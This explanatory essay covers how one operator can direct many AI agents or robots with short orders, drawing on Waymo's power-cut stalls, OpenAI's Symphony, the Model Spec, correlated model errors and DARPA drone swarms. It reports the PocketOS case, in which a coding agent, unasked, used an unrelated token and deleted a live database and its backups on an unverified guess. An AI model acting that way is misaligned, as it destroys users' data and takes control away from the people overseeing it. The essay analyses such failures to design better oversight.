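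Claude Code has moved in the same direction since the February study. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and it caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. Both companies are reporting on their own products, but an automated check doesn't get tired over a long shift as a human reviewer can.

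### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait until someone replies. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out, so many cars asked at once.

Waymo (2026) gives the most detailed account in a January filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. It says that some signals were out by noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

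Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes stops in ordinary traffic, and over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars, which they put at more than 1,500. The cars also got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

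Waits can lengthen suddenly even when requests rise gradually. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute from driverless cars. At 35 requests a minute, waits stay fairly short. At 50, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The last one will wait seven and a half minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

Stopping when in doubt isn't cautious if the car blocks people who need to get past, as the waiting cars did. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company.

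KQED also reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but in a power cut hundreds of them need the same confirmation within an hour or two. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, and said afterwards that it was adjusting them to suit its current scale.

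Waymo's remedy works much like a pooled question. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals surge, and they can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there no longer have to contact remote staff about a dark signal, a Waymo director explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The extra context makes the cars more confident about why a light is out, so Waymo may not have to lower the confidence they need before driving on.

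But this resolves only the uncertainty that the cars share. Each car still has to judge whether a bus is about to cross its own junction. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes a case where an agent should have asked but didn't. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider.

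The agent needed an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the live database and its backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later explanation of its own behaviour may not describe the real cause. Still, Crane's account leaves little doubt that the agent acted on an unverified assumption, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

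Suppose a successful fix was worth 10 units and losing the live database was worth −10,000. By the formula, the agent should have been more than 99.9% sure before it acted. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that Crane was at his computer and watched it happen, so asking him would have taken little of his time. The agent could also have read Railway's documentation without taking up any of his time.

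A rule that agents must ask before high-stakes actions might not have helped, because the agent apparently thought the stakes were low. It misjudged both the size of the loss and its own chance of being right. An agent can't apply the threshold for asking correctly if it doesn't know what it is about to destroy, so Crane wants the system that carries out a deletion to require a confirmation that the agent can't supply, such as a text message to a person.

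Railway eventually recovered the data, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. By then, car-rental businesses had dealt with customers on a Saturday without records of recent bookings, and Crane had resorted to a three-month-old copy. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to that interface.

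An undo period makes it safer for agents to guess. If it reduces the harm of a wrong deletion from 10,000 units to 30, the threshold falls from 99.9% to 75%. But somebody has to notice the mistake before the 48 hours are up. Crane found out at once, because systems went down and his phone filled with messages. If 20 robots take the contents of aisle 7 to the dock by mistake, nobody may notice until the recipient calls.

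## Instructions given in advance so that orders can be short

An operator can fill many of the gaps in her orders in advance with *standing instructions*, which are goals, limits and defaults that apply to every later order. Writing these takes attention too, but she can do it at a quiet moment instead of while 20 robots wait in an aisle.

Suppose the operator writes a rule that warehouse goods go to storage unless the order names the dock. Thinking it through takes her 12 minutes. If four other agents are stuck while she does this, they lose 48 agent-minutes in total. Asking a pooled question loses 12 agent-minutes each time, so the rule saves time overall from the fifth order onwards.

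The rule also gives the robots the known default they lacked, so an order that leaves out the destination now means storage.

But she has to remember the rule as well. If she names the dock 95% of the time when she wants it, a short order means storage 95% of the time, and acting on it is worth about 8 units per robot. If she is as hurried as before and names it only 25% of the time, the rule doesn't help, and the robots together still lose about 143 units on an average order.

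She should choose the default partly by what happens when she forgets to correct it. Suppose goods sent to storage by mistake are easy to retrieve, so that this error loses 5 units instead of 30. Storage is then the better default if she wants it in more than 27% of her short orders, even though she would correct most of the others.

The rule leaves unclear whether the cleaning cart counts as goods. It also sends frozen food to ordinary storage and doesn't keep robots out of the dock while a truck is reversing. She could add a default for frozen food and a limit for the truck. An order should be able to override the default, but the limit should hold even when she has just typed "dock". For the cart, she might write a goal, such as leaving the aisle ready for whoever works there next. The robots would then have to infer what that person needs.

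Each extra rule is also another rule an agent can break. If an agent follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all 20 rules in a set only 82% of the time.

### Commander's intent

Armies had to give short orders to people they couldn't supervise long before warehouses did. *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* quotes a passage that reads, "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be." Commanders at each lower level add the detail they think necessary and remain free to decide within their own authority.

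Earlier U.S. Army doctrine called this approach *mission command* and defined it as using mission orders to enable "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". By 2019, the Army was using "mission command" for a philosophy, a headquarters function and the computer systems that supported both. According to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the revised manual, ADP 6-0, narrowed the term and brought back "command and control" as the general term.

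The *commander's intent* has three parts. The purpose explains why the operation matters to the larger force, beyond the reason given in the order itself. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, and the end state is how things should stand afterwards. For aisle 7, the operator might write that a crew needs to repair the shelves at two o'clock, that the robots must empty the shelves and keep the floor clear, and that afterwards the goods should be undamaged and easy to bring back.

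This settles more cases than the storage rule does. Goods that have to come back shouldn't go on a truck, the cart has to move because it blocks the crew, and a robot that finds overflow storage full can look for another place nearby. But it takes longer to write than "to storage", so it saves attention only if it covers several orders or prevents several questions.

Subordinates may change how they carry out an order, and doctrine expects them to do so when the order no longer fits the situation or an unforeseen opportunity appears. They may not replace its purpose or end state with their own. A robot that found a truck at the dock could take the goods out by another door, but it couldn't decide that shipping them would be more useful than repairing the shelves.

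The 2019 manual's principles of mission command include competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, as well as intent. Officers acquire the first three over years of training together. *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* argues that the Army needn't define terms such as "key tasks" and "end state", because soldiers of all grades already understand them. Some other military writers complain that Army leaders confuse mission command with good leadership, and that subordinates still receive constant, detailed guidance. If trained officers find it this hard to work from a short statement of intent, designers shouldn't assume that a sentence of purpose will be enough for a robot.

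### What an overloaded superior gives up

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Real authority belongs to whoever has the information, so a busy superior may lose control without delegating anything.

In one model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. Some projects are disastrous, so nobody picks one blindly. If the superior learns enough, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns enough, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because she has no better information. The more people she supervises, the less she can learn about each one's projects, and the more often she approves whatever they propose.

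A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has little reason to investigate, so he works harder at it when she is too busy to interfere. The drawback is that his favourite project may not be hers.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects compare. Suppose her favourite project is worth 10 units to her, and the subordinate's chance of finding a good project equals the chance that she won't learn enough to choose herself. These are her average results before subtracting the cost of her own effort:

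| Chance that she learns enough | His favourite is worth 8 to her | His favourite is worth 5 to her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 5.1 |

When their interests are close, she does slightly better by being overloaded. When they aren't, she does worse.

The benefit probably doesn't carry over to robots. A robot checks the truck schedule just as thoroughly whether or not its operator is likely to overrule it. If the subordinate in the example always had a 90% chance of finding a good project worth 8 to the superior, overload would lower the superior's result from 8.6 to 7.5. So the operator of 20 robots has less control but gets no extra initiative from them. Standing instructions can reduce the loss by bringing the robots' choices closer to what she wants, even when she has no time to check them.

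### Symphony

OpenAI's figure of three to five sessions per person comes from its own engineers, who were directing Codex, the company's coding agent. In *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) describe Symphony, the *orchestrator* they built in response. An orchestrator is a program that hands tasks to other agents. OpenAI released Symphony in April.

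Engineers write tasks as tickets in Linear, a project-management program. Symphony checks the board every 30 seconds by default, gives each open ticket its own agent and workspace, and restarts agents that crash or show no activity for five minutes. It runs up to ten agents at once unless the team changes the limit. Tickets can depend on other tickets. For example, one software library upgrade started only after the agents had finished a migration it depended on. People review the results.

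Every agent receives the standing instructions with its ticket, in a file called WORKFLOW.md. The file covers steps like marking the ticket as in progress, attaching the code change and adding a video of the new feature. OpenAI's engineers had followed this process for some time without writing it down. If they want every agent to add a reflection on its finished work, they now add a line to the file instead of asking each agent.

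The file doesn't prescribe every step. Early versions of Symphony used Codex only to write code, while a fixed program ran the tests and submitted the change. This proved too restrictive, because Codex could also read reviewers' comments and respond to them. The team therefore gave the agents tools and a goal, much as a manager might. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* also makes this comparison.

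On some teams, the number of merged code changes rose by 500% in the first three weeks. This figure comes from teams OpenAI selected, with no comparison group, and it doesn't measure the value of the changes. Symphony also handles mostly routine work. Engineers still use interactive sessions for problems that are ambiguous or need expert judgment, where short orders are most likely to go wrong.

Somebody also has to review six times as many changes. If a team used to merge 10 a day and spent 15 minutes reviewing each, reviews took two and a half hours a day. At 60 a day, they would take 15 hours unless each review got shorter. InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026) says the main advantage is that mistakes do little harm, since a person can reject bad work. That is true only if the person notices that the work is bad, which the videos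 presumably make easier.

In exchange, the engineers lost the ability to steer agents mid-task. Kotliarskyi and colleagues admit that an agent sometimes produced something that missed the point entirely. They responded by adding tests, tools and documentation so that later agents would do better, rather than fixing the result by hand. In *Building Symphony*, the system's creator compares steering individual sessions to micromanagement. If Codex keeps making the same mistake, he writes, some context is missing from the codebase. When a ticket turns out to be too loose, he rewrites it and moves it to a "Rework" state, and the agent starts over.

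Symphony also discourages questions in some configurations. Under its specification, a question must never leave a run stuck indefinitely, but each team can decide how to prevent this, for example by passing questions to a person. In the specification's example of a high-trust setup, the software approves commands and file changes automatically and treats any request for a person's input as a failure. By default, it retries after 10 seconds and doubles the delay after each further failure, up to five minutes. Unless someone has edited the ticket, the next attempt lacks the same information, so an agent can finish the ticket by guessing but not by asking.

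How well standing instructions work also depends on the codebase. To test Symphony under load, its creator set it to work on a simple to-do app that hadn't been prepared for agents, and had one agent file new feature requests in an endless loop. The orchestrator worked fine, but the agents constantly broke each other's work and struggled to get the app running.

### The developers' own rules

An agent built on a language model also has standing instructions from the company that trained the model. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 covers unstated wishes, the limits of a task and orders from other agents in some detail.

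Under its rules, a model should consider an instruction's intent and wording, and assume that the user wants roughly what a reasonable person would. But it should never pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to write, but it may not message the colleague on its own. By the same logic, a robot told to clear aisle 7 could work out from the schedule where the contents should go, but it could not clear aisle 8 just because that also looked useful.

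For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers the subgoals the model may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when the model has to stop and ask. The Model Spec suggests recording the scope in fields such as permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before it books anything. Once the scope is agreed, the model has to stay within it even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns that too narrow a scope can lead to approval fatigue.

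An agent that delegates work has to hold its subagents to the same scope and pass on any order to stop. Messages from tools and other assistants count only as information by default, and have authority only if someone who holds it has delegated it to them. For example, a user who asks for a new software feature implicitly authorises the agent to follow the project's AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions for coding agents. If an instruction in such a source might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the agent should ask.

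The Model Spec assigns authority by the type of message, so the same order from an orchestrator would presumably count as an instruction in a user message but only as information in a tool's output. A designer who connects agents to each other therefore has to choose deliberately which type of message carries the orders.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to scope or delegation in the December 2025 or August 2026 updates. The October 2026 update may have changed some of these rules.

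Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes explanation more than OpenAI's Model Spec does, though the Model Spec also gives reasons for many of its rules. The constitution describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, and gives advice on difficult trade-offs. Anthropic treats it as the final authority, so any other instruction or training should fit both its letter and its spirit. A program can check whether an agent has stayed under $4,000 more easily than whether it has understood a reason. But a reason may still help in a case that no rule covers, as the commander's purpose does with the cleaning cart.

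Models don't always follow such rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the Model Spec's text-only rules. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts aren't weighted by importance or frequency, so these figures don't measure compliance in everyday use. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses, which may have raised its own score. The published tests didn't yet cover agents that act through tools, which are the ones an operator most needs to know about.

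### When standing instructions fail

Suppose that in March the warehouse starts shipping most goods as soon as an aisle is cleared. The operator gets used to this and stops naming the dock, but the storage rule from January is still in force. All 20 robots therefore take the goods to storage and lose 600 units, whereas without the rule they would have been unsure and might have asked.

If the rule gives the wrong answer with probability *s*, the group earns 200 − 800*s* units per order on average. If the robots instead ask a pooled question and the operator answers at once, the group earns 188, so asking is better when the rule is wrong more than 1.5% of the time. If she takes five minutes to answer and each waiting robot loses 1 unit a minute, the group earns only 88 by asking, and asking is better only when the rule is wrong more than 14% of the time. A busy operator therefore has reason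 to tolerate a rule that is somewhat out of date, though probably not one written before the whole business changed.

She can give rules an expiry date, as the Model Spec does for scopes, which end at a set time unless the user confirms a new one. Renewing rules takes less attention than discovering the problem from a customer. A new rule may not reach every agent at once. Symphony applies an edited workflow file to future runs but doesn't have to restart agents that are already working, so some agents may follow the old version for a while after others have the new one.

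Rules can also contradict each other or a later order. The Model Spec gives priority to the instruction with more authority, or to the later one if their authority is equal. That works well for defaults but is risky for limits. If the operator forbade driving behind a reversing truck on Monday and types "dock, now" on Friday, she has probably forgotten about the truck rather than changed her mind. The Model Spec partly addresses this by letting context override some defaults but requiring an explicit instruction to override others. An operator could likewise require that an order name any limit it overrides.

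Contradictions are easy to miss when writing a long document. In one passage of Symphony's draft specification, an unreadable workflow file blocks new tasks until someone fixes it, while in another the service should carry on with the last version that worked. Different programmers might reconcile these passages differently. Kotliarskyi and colleagues had Codex build Symphony from the specification in five additional programming languages and used the results to find such ambiguities. An operator could similarly test her rules by giving the same order to several simulated robots and checking where their plans differ.

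Testing can't cover cases that nobody thought of. A rule can make them harder to notice, because a robot that has a destination for "goods" has no obvious reason to hesitate over a pallet of damaged batteries. Yang and colleagues found that models guess common requirements much better than conditional ones. This suggests writing down the exceptions peculiar to this warehouse first, because a model can't have learned them elsewhere.

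OpenAI's engineers found many of their missing rules by letting agents fail and then fixing the instructions. This does little harm when the failure is a code change that a reviewer can reject. In a warehouse, an operator using the same method might add the rule about frozen food only after the first pallet had thawed.

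## When every agent misreads the order in the same way

All 20 robots can go to the wrong place even when no outdated rule sends them there. If every robot runs a copy of the same language model and gets the same three words and the same truck schedule, all 20 will usually choose the same destination. Adding robots doesn't make a shared misreading less likely, and when one happens, more robots go to the wrong place.

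### Why copies agree

Copies of a model can give different answers, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. But the copies can differ only as much as the model's probabilities allow, which is often very little. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, had models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English 50 times each. One phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Qwen3-8B produced the first reading every time, while Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, always produced the second.

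Training models to follow instructions seems to cause much of this. Before that training, the smaller model gave the first reading 36% of the time and the second 46%. The researchers chose this phrase as an illustration, but across all the sentences they tested, the trained models showed about three-quarters less variety of meaning by the researchers' measure.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a similar result with numbers. A model saw examples such as [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, which fit both "pick the first number" and "pick the even number". The researchers intended the even number, but the model never chose it. When the examples ruled out "pick the first number", the model chose the even number 94% of the time.

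A robot that is 80% sure the operator means storage will still go to storage every time, rather than four times out of five. Every copy has the same 20% doubt about what the operator wants.

### The same average with a wider spread

At 80% confidence, the 20 robots gain 40 units on average, whether they make their mistakes separately or together. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is larger when they make them together. It is 16 units for one robot, and it grows with the square root of the number of robots if their errors are independent, to 16 × √20, or about 72, but in proportion to their number if they share a reading, to 16 × 20 = 320.

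| 20 robots, each 80% sure | Independent errors | Shared reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | about 72 | 320 |
| Chance of a loss | about 20% | 20% |
| Usual size of a loss | 40 or 80 | 600 |

The chance of a loss is about the same in both columns, but the losses are much larger with a shared reading. The group then either gains 200 units or loses 600, whereas with independent errors it would lose 200 or more about once in 400 orders.

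Real agents fall somewhere in between. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, a group of N agents varies like a smaller group of independent ones, whose size is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured ρ for teams of up to 30 copies of one model on maths, science and general knowledge questions. Across 13 fairly small models, ρ averaged 0.78, because copies tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong. At that value, 20 robots vary as much as 1.3 independent ones would, and the standard deviation is about 285.

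An operator who can absorb an occasional loss of 600 units may not care whether her agents' errors are shared or independent. Over 100 orders, each with a separate 20% chance of a shared misreading, she would still expect to gain 4,000 units. But if a loss of 500 units would close the warehouse, each order would have a 20% chance of closing it when the agents share a reading, and almost no chance when their errors are independent.

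The spread also matters when the harm can't be undone. If four robots put goods on the dock by mistake, the driver will probably wait for the rest of the load, and someone may notice. If 20 do it, the truck is full and leaves.

An operator who notices a misreading late has a further problem, because the next misreading may not be independent of the first. A model that takes "clear" to mean storage on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. If she finds out after three such orders, she has lost 1,800 units.

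### How alike different models are

The operator could give the robots different models. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and several large studies suggest that they often don't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies, so using better models may make the remaining errors more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

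Warehouse orders are more like questions of interpretation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on one kind of interpretation, judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. People share misreadings too, but apparently less often, since ten people judging similar sentences were equivalent to between four and six independent judges, by a rough estimate.

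These averages can still understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be quite a bit lower or higher.

Much of the theory comes from research on hiring, where *algorithmic monoculture* means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can leave everyone worse off than separate, noisier judgements would, even when the shared algorithm looks like the best choice for each of them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants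 at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Some researchers think monoculture is less harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture isn't a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere. But if one firm wrongly rejects an applicant, another may still hire them, while the warehouse operator bears the consequences of what all 20 robots do.

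### Mixing models, rewording and voting

Suppose half the robots run Qwen3-8B and half run Qwen3-14B, and the two models disagree about aisle 7 as they did about the cat. Ten robots go to storage and ten go to the dock. Whichever destination the operator wanted, the group gains 100 units and loses 300, for a net loss of 200. She has replaced a gamble that gains 40 units on average with a certain loss, and she also has to find out which half went where.

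Making each robot's choice more random has a similar effect. If each robot picks storage 80% of the time and the dock 20% of the time, it matches what the operator wants only 68% of the time, and the group loses 56 units on average. Randomness makes the robots' choices more varied but gives them no new information about the operator. Fortuna and Bertalanič found something similar when they increased the randomness of one model. A team more often included at least one right answer, but its majority vote was no more accurate because the extra answers were scattered among the wrong ones.

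Changing the prompt doesn't seem to help much either. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones whether the prompt was the original, a reworded version, or one with the answer options in reverse order. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9.

Prompts can make open-ended writing more varied. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that models give strikingly similar replies and that prompting or other adjustments at the time of use wouldn't be enough to fix this. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticised the comparison behind that claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that prompting reliably increased variety. Even so, 80.5% of the replies they collected to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to a river. Variety also doesn't help with destinations as it does with metaphors,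 because the operator wants only one destination.

Voting works better against mistakes that only one agent makes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program from the same specification, but used coding agents instead of people. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed an initial screening. In a million random tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

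Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the original average. But some groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members made the same mistake. The most common shared mistake was a tempting shortcut in geometry, and another arose because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

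For an operator, the best use of a second model may be to detect doubt before any robot moves. If two models misread orders with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to explain why choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. They tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Cross-family pairs had less correlated errors than same-family pairs (0.26 versus 0.36), but both models in a pair accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time versus 9.8%). With another method of reading the verdicts, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

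Suppose each model misreads 20% of the warehouse's orders and the robots act only if both models agree. With a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong about 10% of the time, which halves the chance of losing 600 units. The average gain rises from 40 to 81 units, even though the robots do nothing when the models disagree. With a correlation of 0.26, it rises to 87. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adding a second model that isn't a copy of the first.

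A disagreement also shows the operator what to clarify. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model translated a programming task into two formal languages. Its answers mostly agreed within each language but differed between the two on how to read a case the task left open. Someone who had tried only one language would have seen strong agreement and no reason to ask. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a single model to list the possible readings of a request with an answer for each. The robots' software could do the same and turn the list into one pooled question.

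### Trying a reading on one robot first

The robots could also test their reading of the order by sending one of them ahead. That robot takes a load to storage while the other 19 wait, and the operator checks where it went. If it went to the wrong place, she corrects the group.

The first robot gains 2 units on average. The other 19 then know where to go and gain 10 each, so the trial is worth 192 units minus whatever is lost by looking. A pooled question is worth 200 units minus whatever is lost by asking. The trial is therefore better only if asking loses over 8 units more than looking does. With four other agents stuck, asking loses 12 units, so looking must lose fewer than 4, which means she would have to look and decide in under a minute.

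That seems feasible if she only has to notice a dot on the map moving toward storage, but it takes longer if she has to remember why she wanted the aisle cleared.

The trial becomes less attractive as the robots become less sure. At 57% confidence, looking would have to lose about 17 fewer units than asking, which is impossible if asking loses only 12. The trial also works badly when a single mistake is very harmful. If a wrong delivery loses 990 units instead of 30, the first robot loses 190 on average, which cancels out everything the other 19 gain.

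Software companies often release a change on a small scale first and call that release a *canary*. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes sending 1–5% of traffic to each new version of an agent while tracking errors and transfers to human staff. One robot out of 20 is 5%, the top of that range. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting a stop condition in advance and deciding who has the authority to stop the trial. It also warns that restoring the old version doesn't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world.

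In the warehouse, someone has to decide what happens if the operator never checks the trial load. If the other 19 robots set off after ten minutes without an objection, a busy operator's silence counts as approval, and the average falls back to 40 units, minus any loss from the delay. The trial load also has to be typical, because a robot correctly taking canned food to storage is no evidence of where the frozen food should go.

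### One correction for all of them

A shared misreading is easier to correct if the operator checks in time. Suppose she checks one robot while it is still easy to turn around. If all 20 share a reading, she learns whether the whole group is wrong and can fix it with one order, so the average rises from 40 units to 200, before counting her time. If their errors are independent, she learns about only that robot, and the average rises from 40 to 48. On average, four of the 20 are still going the wrong way in that case before she checks, and she would have to check nearly every robot to be sure of finding them all.

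Agents that share a control program can also share lasting improvements. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots shared one control program that learned from what all of them did. Their success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The operator of a mixed fleet might instead have to find and fix a separate fault in each model.

When very different models all misread an order in the same way, the problem may be the order's wording. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models' answers to about 12,000 test questions and found seven on which at least 36 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one answer was correct. If an operator's robots all misread her order and go to storage, she may likewise find that anyone would have read it that way and that she needs to reword it.

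But one correction may not remove every effect of the first reading. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) studies conversations in which the user makes an ambiguous request and clarifies it later. A model may, for example, rewrite a program but keep a structure that made sense only under the first reading. All 20 agents could similarly keep the same part of the old plan, such as a route that passes the dock. It may be safer to have them start again from a complete order, as Symphony does when an engineer rewrites a ticket.

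## Drone swarms: choosing from a fixed list of tactics

Operators of some drone swarms give orders by choosing from a fixed list of tactics. Engineers have decided beforehand what each tactic makes the vehicles do, so the vehicles don't have to interpret an ambiguous word like "clear". One of the best-documented examples comes from OFFSET, a program of the U.S. defence research agency DARPA that tested swarms in mock towns on army training grounds. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard the operators of one such swarm had to work.

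### One order, five drones

The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, wears a virtual-reality headset that shows a model of the town with the vehicles in it. To inspect a building, she points a hand controller at it and picks "Surveil". A program called the dispatcher then assigns the job to free vehicles with suitable cameras, giving priority to those closest to the building. This tactic takes five drones, four for the walls and one for the roof (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). Each drone plans its own route.

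The commander can also draw the area to search and name particular vehicles instead of leaving the choice to the dispatcher. The team sets most of the timing in a mission plan that it writes and tests in simulation beforehand. Some tactics in the plan start at once, some start when an earlier one finishes, and others wait for the commander's signal.

In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. This is nearly the opposite of commander's intent, which states a purpose and leaves the steps to subordinates. A tactic for inspecting a building fixes the steps but doesn't include the reason for the inspection. If the commander is looking for a person who runs next door, the drones keep circling the original building.

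An order can also be less specific than a tactic. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method, tried at an earlier OFFSET exercise, in which the user marks the regions that matter most. The drones then try to divide their time among regions according to those weights, so a block with 60% of the weight should get 60% of their time. The user doesn't have to manage individual drones, which need to infer very little about what she wants.

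### What the list doesn't settle

Besides choosing a tactic, the commander or the system must choose which vehicles will carry it out. On some shifts, the OFFSET team mixed real vehicles with simulated ones, and the dispatcher did not distinguish between them. At one point, the commander was supposed to launch only simulated drones, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew nearby. The commander therefore had to select the simulated drones one by one, and later described feeling "red lined" in such situations.

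The order to inspect a building was clear, but it lacked a constraint on which drones to use. The dispatcher's behaviour was at least predictable, so the commander knew it might choose a real drone and could prevent this, though doing so took a lot of attention. If the agent had sometimes inferred the constraint, the commander would have found it harder to know when to check.

A teammate decided which tactics the commander should issue and passed on requests in speech, such as to inspect a certain building in the northwest corner. The commander had to turn these requests into menu choices, so the vehicles didn't have to interpret free-form orders. Both commanders said that talking to teammates added to their workload, partly because they had to work out what people were asking for.

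A language model could take over this step by turning a sentence into a completed menu entry, which the commander would then check. The OFFSET menu could already fill in some of the fields when a commander pointed at a building or vehicle. The commander could change them or reject the order, and had to start the tactic by hand. Other orders ran instantly, including "Stop", "Return to launch" and a fully automatic "Surveil". Before launching part of a mission plan, the commander could also highlight the vehicles and areas that part would use.

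Checking a completed entry can be much quicker than answering a question. Suppose a program turns "Clear aisle 7" into a form with "storage" filled in, and the operator needs 15 seconds to check it. If four other agents are stuck while she does, the check loses 1 unit. If the program is right 80% of the time and she corrects the rest, the 20 robots gain 199 units on average, compared with 40 if they guess. But if she starts every task without reading the form, the robots are again acting on a guess.

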